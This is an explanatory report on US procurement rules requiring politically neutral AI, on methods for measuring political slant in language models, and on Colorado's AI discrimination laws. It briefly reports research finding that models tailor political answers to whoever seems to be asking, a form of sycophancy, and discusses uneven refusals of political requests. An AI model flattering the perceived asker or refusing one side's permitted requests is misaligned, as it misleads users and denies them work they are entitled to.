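President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory.

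The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

If an agency employee asks the assistant for a speech against abortion, the exception covers the speech because she asked for that side. If she asks "Is abortion wrong?" and the assistant says yes, the case is less clear, because she prompted a judgement but not that particular one. It seems better to read the exception narrowly, so that it covers only the particular judgements users ask for. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to give one party's answer to every political question and claim that users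 had prompted those answers.

"Readily accessible" is even vaguer. The order requires the budget office to let vendors meet the second principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. So a developer that publishes a rule telling its model to call slavery wrong has probably made that judgement accessible. The case is weaker if only the contracting officer sees the document, because the end user is the employee who types the question.

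On this reading, the second principle is closer to a disclosure rule than a neutrality rule, and a vendor could sell a model with a declared leaning. But the exception applies only to the ban on building in judgements. The requirement that the model be a neutral tool has no exception, so an agency that disliked the leaning could rely on that requirement instead.

Ceron and colleagues found political stances even in base models. Because the ban includes the word "intentionally", it would not obviously apply to a slant that the developer never chose. It is less clear whether it would apply once the developer has measured the slant and left it in place.

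### What a vendor supplies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to request at least four things when they buy a language model:

- An acceptable use policy, which separates proper from improper uses.
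- A model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores.
- Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
- A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

Large developers usually publish the first three anyway, so the minimum costs them little, and it may tell an agency little about slant. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as it may for a chatbot that the public will use. It can ask for:

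- System prompts, particularly instructions for questions on which the evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation.
- The kinds of output that filters block.
- The methods and results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.
- Any training that took place outside the US, and in which country.
- Any changes made to comply with another government's regulations.

Agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where they can.

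The question about foreign regulation is awkward for the example assistant's provider because it retrained its Chinese version to pass China's content tests. Even if the provider sells agencies a different version, it will have to show that none of that retraining carried over to the version they buy.

Many federal contractors did not build the model they sell. Vought accepts that a reseller will know less than the developer and tells agencies to take this into account. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), argues that such firms generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. It adds that developers typically do not tell business customers whether they have configured a model to satisfy foreign law. This is a fair complaint about liability, but it also explains why the government asks. If the seller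 cannot find out how somebody else has steered a model, the agency buying it is even less likely to know.

### Losing the contract

Agencies should state that the relevant requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". Breaking a material term can justify termination for default, in which the government ends a contract because the contractor has failed to perform. If the vendor doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period and the agency ends the contract, the order makes the vendor pay to remove the model. One slanted answer should not be enough to end a contract, because Vought ties termination to cases where a vendor refuses to correct an identified failure.

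Materiality could also matter under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a contractor that knowingly makes a materially false claim for payment. Courts do not treat a contract's own label as decisive on materiality, but a vendor that certified its model as neutral while holding test results that showed the opposite would be taking a serious risk.

### What falls outside the memorandum

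The memorandum does not bind national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. An agency that downloads a model under a free, open-source licence does not have to apply the requirements, but it should check the model against the principles before use. Under this memorandum, a Chinese model with free weights could therefore require less paperwork than the paid example assistant.

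The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no end date, so agencies would still have to buy compliant models, but they would no longer have the current instructions for checking them.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the principles into a contract clause. The clause applies where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

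The clause is stricter than the order in two ways. First, a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, even unintentionally. Second, the only exception is when a user explicitly requests a particular perspective, so publishing a judgement does not excuse it. A user who asks "Is abortion wrong?" has not requested a particular perspective, so an assistant that answers yes or no would probably break the clause, while one that surveys the main views would comply.

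Taken literally, the ban on favouring any viewpoint goes too far. If an employee asks whether burning coal warms the climate, a truthful answer favours one side of a political argument. The clause does not rank its two principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, but the question is factual, and a sensible contracting officer would put truth-seeking first. The same literal reading would forbid a model from volunteering that slavery was wrong. The department seems unlikely to end a contract over that, but the vendor has to rely on its judgment.

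The contractor must test for ideological bias, recheck compliance every year, and give the department a summary of the results on request. If the department finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost. If the contractor fails to do so in the time allowed, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend some functions, give the contractor a poor performance record, or end the contract. The clause binds subcontractors at every tier. It has no separate term on refusals, but a model that refused one party's requests more often than another's would have difficulty meeting the neutrality term.

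### The General Services Administration and refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other agencies can order, so its terms reach much further than one department's. In March, GSA released the first draft of its AI terms, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which named DEI as a dogma and left out the exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily see. Under the draft, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies.

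That term would have covered much more than political slant. If an agency had asked the assistant for an advertisement attacking a critic of the government, the provider could not have cited its own use policy as a reason to decline. But the draft did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. The provider would have had to remove a refusal written into a system prompt or filter, but could have kept the same refusal if the model had learned it in training. This gives developers a reason to build their restrictions into the weights. China's testing standard gives them the same incentive, though for a very different purpose.

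GSA published a second draft in June. It added written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination, and a cap on the cost of removing a model (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The current version took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulation that applies before formal rulemaking is complete.

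The GSA has dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements, and most references to the Unbiased AI Principles, from its AI acquisition policy. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. It must report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the value of the affected order.

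The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. On request, contractors must still supply documents and test methods tied to the principles, as Will (2026) notes in *'Hallelujah'*. Will's news summary of the changes does not mention a ban on refusals, but a vendor that wants to keep its use policy should check the full clause before signing.

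### Whether vendors have lost work over neutrality

The government's best-known break with a model supplier was over permitted uses, not neutrality. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by Burr & Forman, describes how the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after that dispute, before GSA released its March draft. According to the contracting blog Capture Corner, GSA restored Anthropic to its civilian contract schedules on 3 April 2026, after a court injunction, while a separate Pentagon measure remained in force. The dispute shows that a supplier can lose federal business over its policies, but it does not show how agencies enforce neutrality.

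It is harder to establish whether an agency has refused or ended a contract under the principles themselves, because an agency that dislikes a model's answers can choose another bid, and a vendor that gets a warning has good reason to fix the model quietly.

### The objection that the order takes sides

The order requires neutrality and also lists ideas it treats as ideological. Its description of DEI includes critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order names no dogma associated with the political right. A developer could reasonably conclude that it is more likely to lose a contract over a left-leaning slant than over a right-leaning one.

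The government's answer, as the order sets it out, is that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". On this view, the order singles out DEI because it has made models inaccurate, and the words "such as" leave room for other dogmas. The order gives three examples:

- A model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings.
- A model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups.
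- A model that asserted that nobody should "misgender" another person, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The order also describes its rules as purchasing policy and says the government should hesitate to regulate how private models work. First Amendment limits on purchasing conditions are a separate matter.

The first example is good because a picture of a Viking can be historically wrong. The second describes unequal treatment, which a neutral rule would also cover. Both concern images, although the principles apply to language models. The third is a moral judgement. Most people would find it absurd, but it cannot be settled by checking facts.

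The answer is weaker for the list of concepts, because some of them involve claims that researchers can test. If a user asks whether employers treat Muslim applicants differently, a truthful answer might cite Weichselbaumer's experiment, in which German employers were much less likely to respond well to an applicant with a Turkish name and a headscarf. An official might see this as DEI. The assistant can reduce that risk, and be more accurate, by reporting what the employers did without saying whether their bias was unconscious, which the experiment did not measure. But a vendor shouldn't have to guess which findings an official will consider ideological.

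Later texts have moved away from the order's wording. M-26-04 and the Energy Department's clause restate the neutrality principle without mentioning DEI, and GSA has removed its list of principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told Will that GSA's changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that "ideological content" still has no clear meaning. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, but sees less room for this than in the drafts, which seems right. But none of these changes amends the order, which still binds agencies.

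### A disclosure for the example assistant

The provider might submit the following to an agency that has asked for more than the minimum. The facts and figures are invented.

> 1. **Documents.** We attach our acceptable use policy, the system card and a user guide.
> 2. **Feedback.** Users can report a false or slanted answer with the button below it. A named member of staff reviews each report.
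> 3. **Judgements we built in.** On questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as abortion, we trained the assistant to describe the main views and take no side unless the user requests one. We also trained it to say that slavery and genocide are wrong. Users can open these rules from the chat window.
> 4. **System prompt and persona.** We attach the full system prompt. The agency version omits the blunt, friendly persona of our public product. In our tests, the assistant took sides more often with that persona.
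> 5. **Filters.** Our filters block sexual content involving children and instructions for making weapons. An earlier filter also blocked some medical questions about abortion. We have corrected it.
> 6. **Bias tests.** We gave the assistant 600 pairs of matching requests from the political left and right. It refused 7 from the left and 13 from the right. We attach the prompts and our method.
> 7. **Foreign training and rules.** Raters in Ireland did part of the post-training. We retrained a separate version to meet China's content rules, and the agency version uses neither its weights nor its additional training data. To comply with EU law, we mark the output of all versions as AI-generated.

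The third item relies on the order's exception, so it mentions that users can read the rules. It would not alone satisfy the Energy Department, whose clause has no exception for published judgements. The difference in the sixth item could easily be due to chance, but the provider is wise to report it. An agency running its own tests might find the same pattern and ask why the provider left it out. A reseller could describe any prompts and filters it had added, but it would need the provider's help with almost everything else.

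## Testing for political and cultural slant

In the invented disclosure to a federal agency, the example assistant refused 7 left-leaning requests and 13 matching right-leaning ones. Besides counting refusals, researchers look for slant by giving models political quizzes, comparing how they answer opposing requests, asking people how biased the answers seem, and comparing the opinions models express with national survey results. These methods often give different results for the same model, so a regulator or buyer needs to know how the testers measured slant before relying on their result.

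### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a quiz written for people. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, lists statements to agree or disagree with and places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. According to *MillStone* (2025), early studies all found a broadly centre-left lean by US standards. More recent studies have mostly found the same. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) placed 96.3% of the models it tested in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, but found that quiz scores did not predict how models behaved on a practical task.

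There are several reasons to distrust the scores. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) points out that many quizzes offer no balanced or uncertain answer, which can exaggerate bias. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer questions from two quizzes. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that standard audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, so some of the apparent lean may be sycophancy.

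Tests that force a model to choose a side can produce extreme results. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

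The objection has some merit. About a week later, 160 ChatGPT users asked the chatbot election questions from their own accounts, and researchers found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote (Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026)). But the objection is weaker for products that businesses build through the developer interface, because their users may not get whatever caution OpenAI adds to ChatGPT.

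### Paired prompts

Paired prompts test for slant without requiring the model to state an opinion. The tester makes the same request for two opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for one party's health policy and another for its rival's, and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated version with 1,350 pairs, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model had refused.

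In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison is not quite fair, as Anthropic partly concedes, because it gave its own models a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. The requests are mostly about US politics. Each conversation also ends after one answer, so the test would miss slant that builds up over a longer exchange.

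Anthropic has kept using the test. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories that argue a position and requests to persuade the user. With scores this close to 100%, the test can hardly separate one good model from another.

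OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five versions of each question. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, and each topic has a neutral version, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged version of each. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- Dismissing the user's view.
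- Amplifying the user's view.
- Presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Covering one side more fully than the other.
- Refusing a political question without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

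OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is small partly because the total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and code, and 0.01% of a billion responses is still 100,000. The overall score doesn't show the direction of bias, so a model that leans left on half the topics and right on the other half could score the same as one that always leans left. OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search, although search is the part of ChatGPT that the EU's Digital Services Act covers.

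A test that sends every prompt from a blank account also misses personalisation. The 160 users in the midterm study asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two grading models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small, and the Algorithms+Elections Project calls its analysis preliminary, but neither developer's published test seems designed to detect it.

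### Refusal rates

Refusals are easy to count, and an unexplained gap between the refusal rates for two political sides is hard to defend. An overall rate can hide such a gap. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate in Anthropic's 2025 test, at 9%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it refused one side more often. China's official test has the same weakness because it caps refusals across a whole bank of questions.

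Testers also have to decide what counts as refusing. A reply that only calls the issue complicated is polite but useless, and some graders accept it as an answer. The language of the question matters too. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a test in which Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when testers asked in Russian. A company that tests only in English may therefore miss its chatbot's worst refusals.

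### Asking people what they see

Some researchers ask people directly whether they see slant in models' answers, since slant matters mainly for its effect on people. *AI's Political Architecture* describes research in which 10,007 Americans made 180,000 assessments of models' answers. Participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. They judged one widely used model to lean left on 24 of 30 topics. On average, they saw less slant when the researchers had told models to be more neutral.

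These ratings capture something an automated grader may miss, but raters can also see slant in accurate answers they dislike. Human graders were also less consistent in Anthropic's checks, agreeing with each other on 85% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92%. However, two models trained on similar text could agree because they miss the same things.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Testers ask people on each side of an issue whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choose the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides reach. Suppose 80% of people who favour legal abortion and 40% of opponents approve of one answer, while 65% of each group approve of another. Testers would choose the second answer. A regulator could apply this rule without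 deciding who is right about abortion, but it would still have to decide which groups count as sides.

### One newspaper test and its replication

In June 2026 the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), a test of the models behind popular chatbots. It reported that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeats the test and then loosens its conditions. The newspaper had told the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title.

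| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The replication used only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

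Under a stricter grading scheme that also considered emphasis and conclusions, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions were still at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1% were even-handed. A thirty-word answer has little room for two sides, so the newspaper's instructions probably explain most of the one-sidedness but not the underlying lean.

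European tests have also produced different results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that a Danish team tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 and concluded that they were biased and that people should not use them for political advice. The two countries have different parties, and the teams tested different sets of models, so both findings could be right.

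Verdicts on Grok have varied particularly widely. The newspaper's result in the table comes from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Test | Method | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paired prompts | 96% even-handed |
| The Decoder | Short answers to political questions | More right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left-leaning ones |
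| Chalmers University of Technology | Writing tasks on Swedish issues | Far from the other models on migration, crime and gender |
| Bot Mutiny | Forced choice of candidate | Republican in 92% of answers |

Some of these differences may be real, because the testers used different versions of Grok over almost a year. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring of how AI systems affect politics. A buyer should at least check that a test covers the version on sale.

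### A worked example with 200 pairs

Suppose the example assistant's maker tests it on 200 pairs of requests about US politics, with one request in each pair arguing from the left and the other from the right. A grading model classifies an answer as full if it does what the user asked and offers real arguments. All the counts here are invented.

The assistant fully answers 184 of the left-leaning requests (92%) and 170 of the right-leaning ones (85%), a difference of 7 percentage points. It fully answers both requests in 160 pairs and neither in 6, so the difference comes from the other 34. In 24 of those it fully answers only the left-leaning request, and in 10 only the right-leaning one. The standard error is √(24 + 10 − (24 − 10)²/200) ÷ 200, or about 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points. The interval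 excludes zero, so an official could reasonably conclude that the assistant favours the left.

The company then has a second model grade the same answers. It also writes 200 new pairs that sound more like ordinary users' questions, and has the first model grade the assistant's answers to those.

| Test | Full answers, left | Full answers, right | Only left full / only right full | Difference | 95% interval |
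|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader, first prompts | 184 | 170 | 24 / 10 | 7.0 points | 1.4 to 12.6 |
| Second grader, same answers | 188 | 180 | 15 / 7 | 4.0 points | −0.6 to 8.6 |
| First grader, new prompts | 191 | 190 | 6 / 5 | 0.5 points | −2.7 to 3.7 |

Only the first row would support a finding of slant. The second grader passes vague replies more readily, a difference that also occurs in practice. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that people disagree, while Claude marked the same pair as uneven. GPT-5 and Claude differed most over Llama 4.

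An interval that includes zero does not show that the assistant is neutral. The second row is compatible with a gap of more than 8 points, which many voters would object to. If the assistant behaved as in the first row, the company would need about 1,600 pairs to reduce the margin to 2 points. It would need more if it wrote several pairs on each topic, because pairs on the same topic tend to produce similar results.

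A company that sees all three rows before deciding which to report can choose the verdict it prefers. It should therefore set the prompts, the grader and the largest acceptable gap in advance, and disclose any other tests it runs. It can also use several graders. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) rechecks its findings with four additional models, chosen for their different owners and reported leanings.

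In *Polistemics* (2026), graders answer only descriptive yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer praises a party's position, and the researchers apply the scoring rules afterwards. A regulator that has the graders' answers but disagrees with the scoring can change the rules without repeating the grading.

### Why neutrality can only be approximated

A better test would not end these disputes if Fisher and colleagues are right that full political neutrality is impossible. They argue that centrism and silence also favour somebody, and that nobody could confirm neutrality even if a model achieved it. Neutrality could mean neutral effects, which are too uncertain to check, or neutral intentions on the developer's part, which outsiders can't see. The ideal also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people value less than others do.

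They conclude, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality is a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, reply without answering directly, set out the reasonable views, or label its answer as partial. Across a whole system, a developer can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's politics, or publish the system's leanings. The eighth way is to have many models with different leanings, so users can compare or choose between them.

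Some of these standards conflict, because a developer that treats all users alike can't also match each user's politics. The drift towards users' own parties in the midterm study is a fault under equal treatment but a modest success if models are meant to match their users.

A regulator that accepts the argument should specify which approximation it wants. Testers can check whether a model describes the main views when nobody has asked it to take a side, but not whether it follows an instruction to "be neutral". Fisher and colleagues also suggest a political nutrition label that would list a system's leanings and their likely sources, with separate versions for different countries and languages. An agency could request one alongside the bias tests that the US budget office already lets it request. It is still an open question who would decide what goes on the label.

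The researchers' own trial shows how much the results depend on the tester's choices. They decided which kind of response was right for each question. GPT-4o matched their choices most closely, describing several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, but it also graded the answers. Human checkers reviewed 15 answers per dataset and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time.

### Separating preference from integrity

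David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, worry that tests do not distinguish bias from judgements based on evidence. A model may criticise one side's policies more often because it is biased or because those policies have worse results. Their Manifund proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, which includes a 2026 update, would measure political preferences and truth-seeking separately.

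*Viewpoint preference* (VP) is a tendency to describe some views, people or institutions more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. *Epistemic integrity* (EI) combines testing claims impartially, weighing evidence objectively, presenting other people's perspectives accurately, recalling facts and making well-calibrated forecasts. Ideological bias (IB) is then

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

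If both measures run from 0 to 1, a model with a preference of 0.6 and an integrity of 0.9 has a bias of 0.06. A model with a preference of 0.2 and an integrity of 0.5 has a bias of 0.10, so it counts as more biased even though its preference is weaker.

Rozado and Tetlock measure integrity with *turnabout tests*, which keep the material the same and reverse the political cue. They ran two sets of tests on thirty models. In the first, models assessed things like mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, while the researchers varied the politics of the person behind them. On average the models slightly favoured left-leaning people, and the more capable models did so less. In the second, models assessed evidence with a political framing, such as research designs and data on whether a policy had worked. The tilt to the left was larger, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement.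 Instructions to be rigorous or to ignore political cues reduced the tilt but did not remove it. The researchers have not yet given the same tasks to people, so it is unclear whether a human official would do better.

Turnabout tests are probably the most useful part for a regulator. If the hiring assistant ranks an applicant lower when her CV lists volunteering for one party instead of another, the regulator can see the fault without settling a political argument. The tests also suit the US purchasing rules, which require both truth-seeking and neutrality. Rozado and Tetlock complain that those rules do not specify how to measure either one or what to do when they conflict.

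The formula is harder to defend as a legal standard. A model with perfect integrity gets a bias score of zero, however strong its preference. That makes sense for a question that evidence can answer. But evidence can't settle whether abortion is wrong, and a model with perfect integrity that told every user abortion was wrong would also score zero. Someone still has to decide how much each part of integrity counts.

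### When the evidence favours one side

Suppose one request in a pair asks the example assistant to argue that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer, and the other asks it to argue that it doesn't. Large studies have found no such link. The assistant would need to give both essays similar depth and similarly strong evidence to score well for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. Because accurate essays would be uneven, it could do that only by inventing evidence for the first or leaving some out of the second.

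*When Roles Fail* (2026) finds that models told to argue for one side while analysing political statements can abandon that role when a fact check contradicts the side they were assigned. A tester who counts only completed arguments would record this as slant.

Fisher and colleagues warn of the opposite fault, false balance, in which a model presents a weak view as equal to a well-supported one. In their trial, they wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on 68.8% of them and avoided answering another 16.7%. *Polistemics* penalises both false certainty, which is claiming more than the evidence supports, and false uncertainty, which is hedging when the evidence is clear.

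A developer can excuse any slanted answer by calling it a matter of evidence. To guard against this, testers can separate factual questions from contested judgements before testing. They can then check the factual answers against the evidence and compare only the answers to contested judgements for equal treatment. For a mixed question such as "Do abortion bans work?", a grader can mark the factual and contested parts separately.

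The sorting is open to dispute and can go out of date. According to the replication of the newspaper test, most Republicans once cited the evidence against tariffs with approval. A model that has repeated that evidence throughout may now look more left-wing, even though its answer has not changed.

### Choosing whom to compare a model with

Measuring cultural slant also requires a baseline, and researchers often use surveys of people's values in many countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's default answers were closest to those of people in the US and some European and South American countries. When they told it to answer as someone from another country would, its answers moved closer to that country's but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another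 language did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's positions change with the language of the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study in which translating a German voting quiz into English moved models' positions by 3.5 points, but *MillStone* cites research that found models, especially large ones, fairly consistent in their value judgements across languages. A company that sells in several countries should probably test in each language rather than rely on either result.

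Survey averages are a doubtful target. If half a population says abortion is never justifiable and the other half says it always is, a model that answers "sometimes" may match the average while representing nobody. Comparing the full spread of answers avoids that mistake, but someone still has to choose which population to compare against. For the example assistant, it could be the company's paying users, the citizens of each country where it operates, everyone who speaks the user's language, or the whole world. The same Spanish reply about abortion might seem balanced in Madrid but radical in San Salvador, where the law bans all abortions.

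More data would make each of these comparisons more precise but would not show which is right. The five models near the middle of Swedish politics might well look left-wing in Texas. A company that calls its assistant culturally balanced should therefore name the population it used for comparison and explain that choice, because a different population could reverse the result without any change to the model.

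## Correcting bias under US deception, discrimination and free-speech law

A company that finds slant or stereotypes when testing its model will usually want to train them out. In the US, this can cause legal trouble, but so can leaving them in. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool may break discrimination law, while the FTC has proposed treating some undisclosed corrections as deception. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits what either kind of law can require. Discrimination, deception and free-speech law are all at issue in a dispute over two Colorado laws that the state has not yet enforced.

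### Colorado's 2024 Act and xAI's suit

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as race or sex. The Act exempted systems that widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. It covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision", such as whom to hire, or are a substantial factor in one. An employer using such a system would have had to assess its impact, keep a risk-management policy and notify applicants, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). After failing to agree on amendments, legislators moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026.

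On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims, based on free speech, equal protection, due process and the limits on states' power over interstate commerce. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, xAI argued that it could comply only by changing how it trains or instructs Grok, and that this would alter the model's speech. xAI also argued that the diversity exception discriminates between viewpoints, because Colorado opposes only the unequal results it dislikes.

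One weakness of the speech argument is that courts usually treat a ban on discriminatory hiring as a rule about conduct, even when it affects what an employer may say. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example that such a ban can make an employer take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". A ranking that determines who gets an interview is closer to that sign than to an essay. xAI would have a better case over Grok's ordinary conversations, but the Act applied to a chatbot only when its output was a substantial factor in a decision about something like a job, a loan or a home.

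The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that companies whose systems produce different results for different groups will feel pressure to adjust those systems by group until the gap closes, so a law against discrimination would cause discrimination. Federal law provides some basis for this worry. Since 1991 Congress has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern.

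But a company can often reduce a gap without adjusting anything by group. If a hiring tool ranks women in headscarves lower, for instance, the company can stop giving it video interviews. Adding points to those women's scores would be much harder to defend.

On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a stay that both sides wanted, without considering who was right. xAI had asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Under the stay, the attorney general may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterwards. Colorado was already preparing to replace the Act.

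### The replacement law and the state of the suit

Colorado repealed the 2024 Act in May 2026 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law has no separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and requires no impact assessments. It applies to technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential government services. A tool that only assists a decision can be covered if its effect on the outcome is more than trivial (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

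Most of the new duties require companies to disclose information. A developer must tell its business customers what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and when they should not use it. The customer must tell people that it uses the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the customer must explain the tool's role and let that person correct wrong data and request human review. Colorado's existing discrimination laws apply to these decisions, but a developer is not liable for a use it did not intend. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

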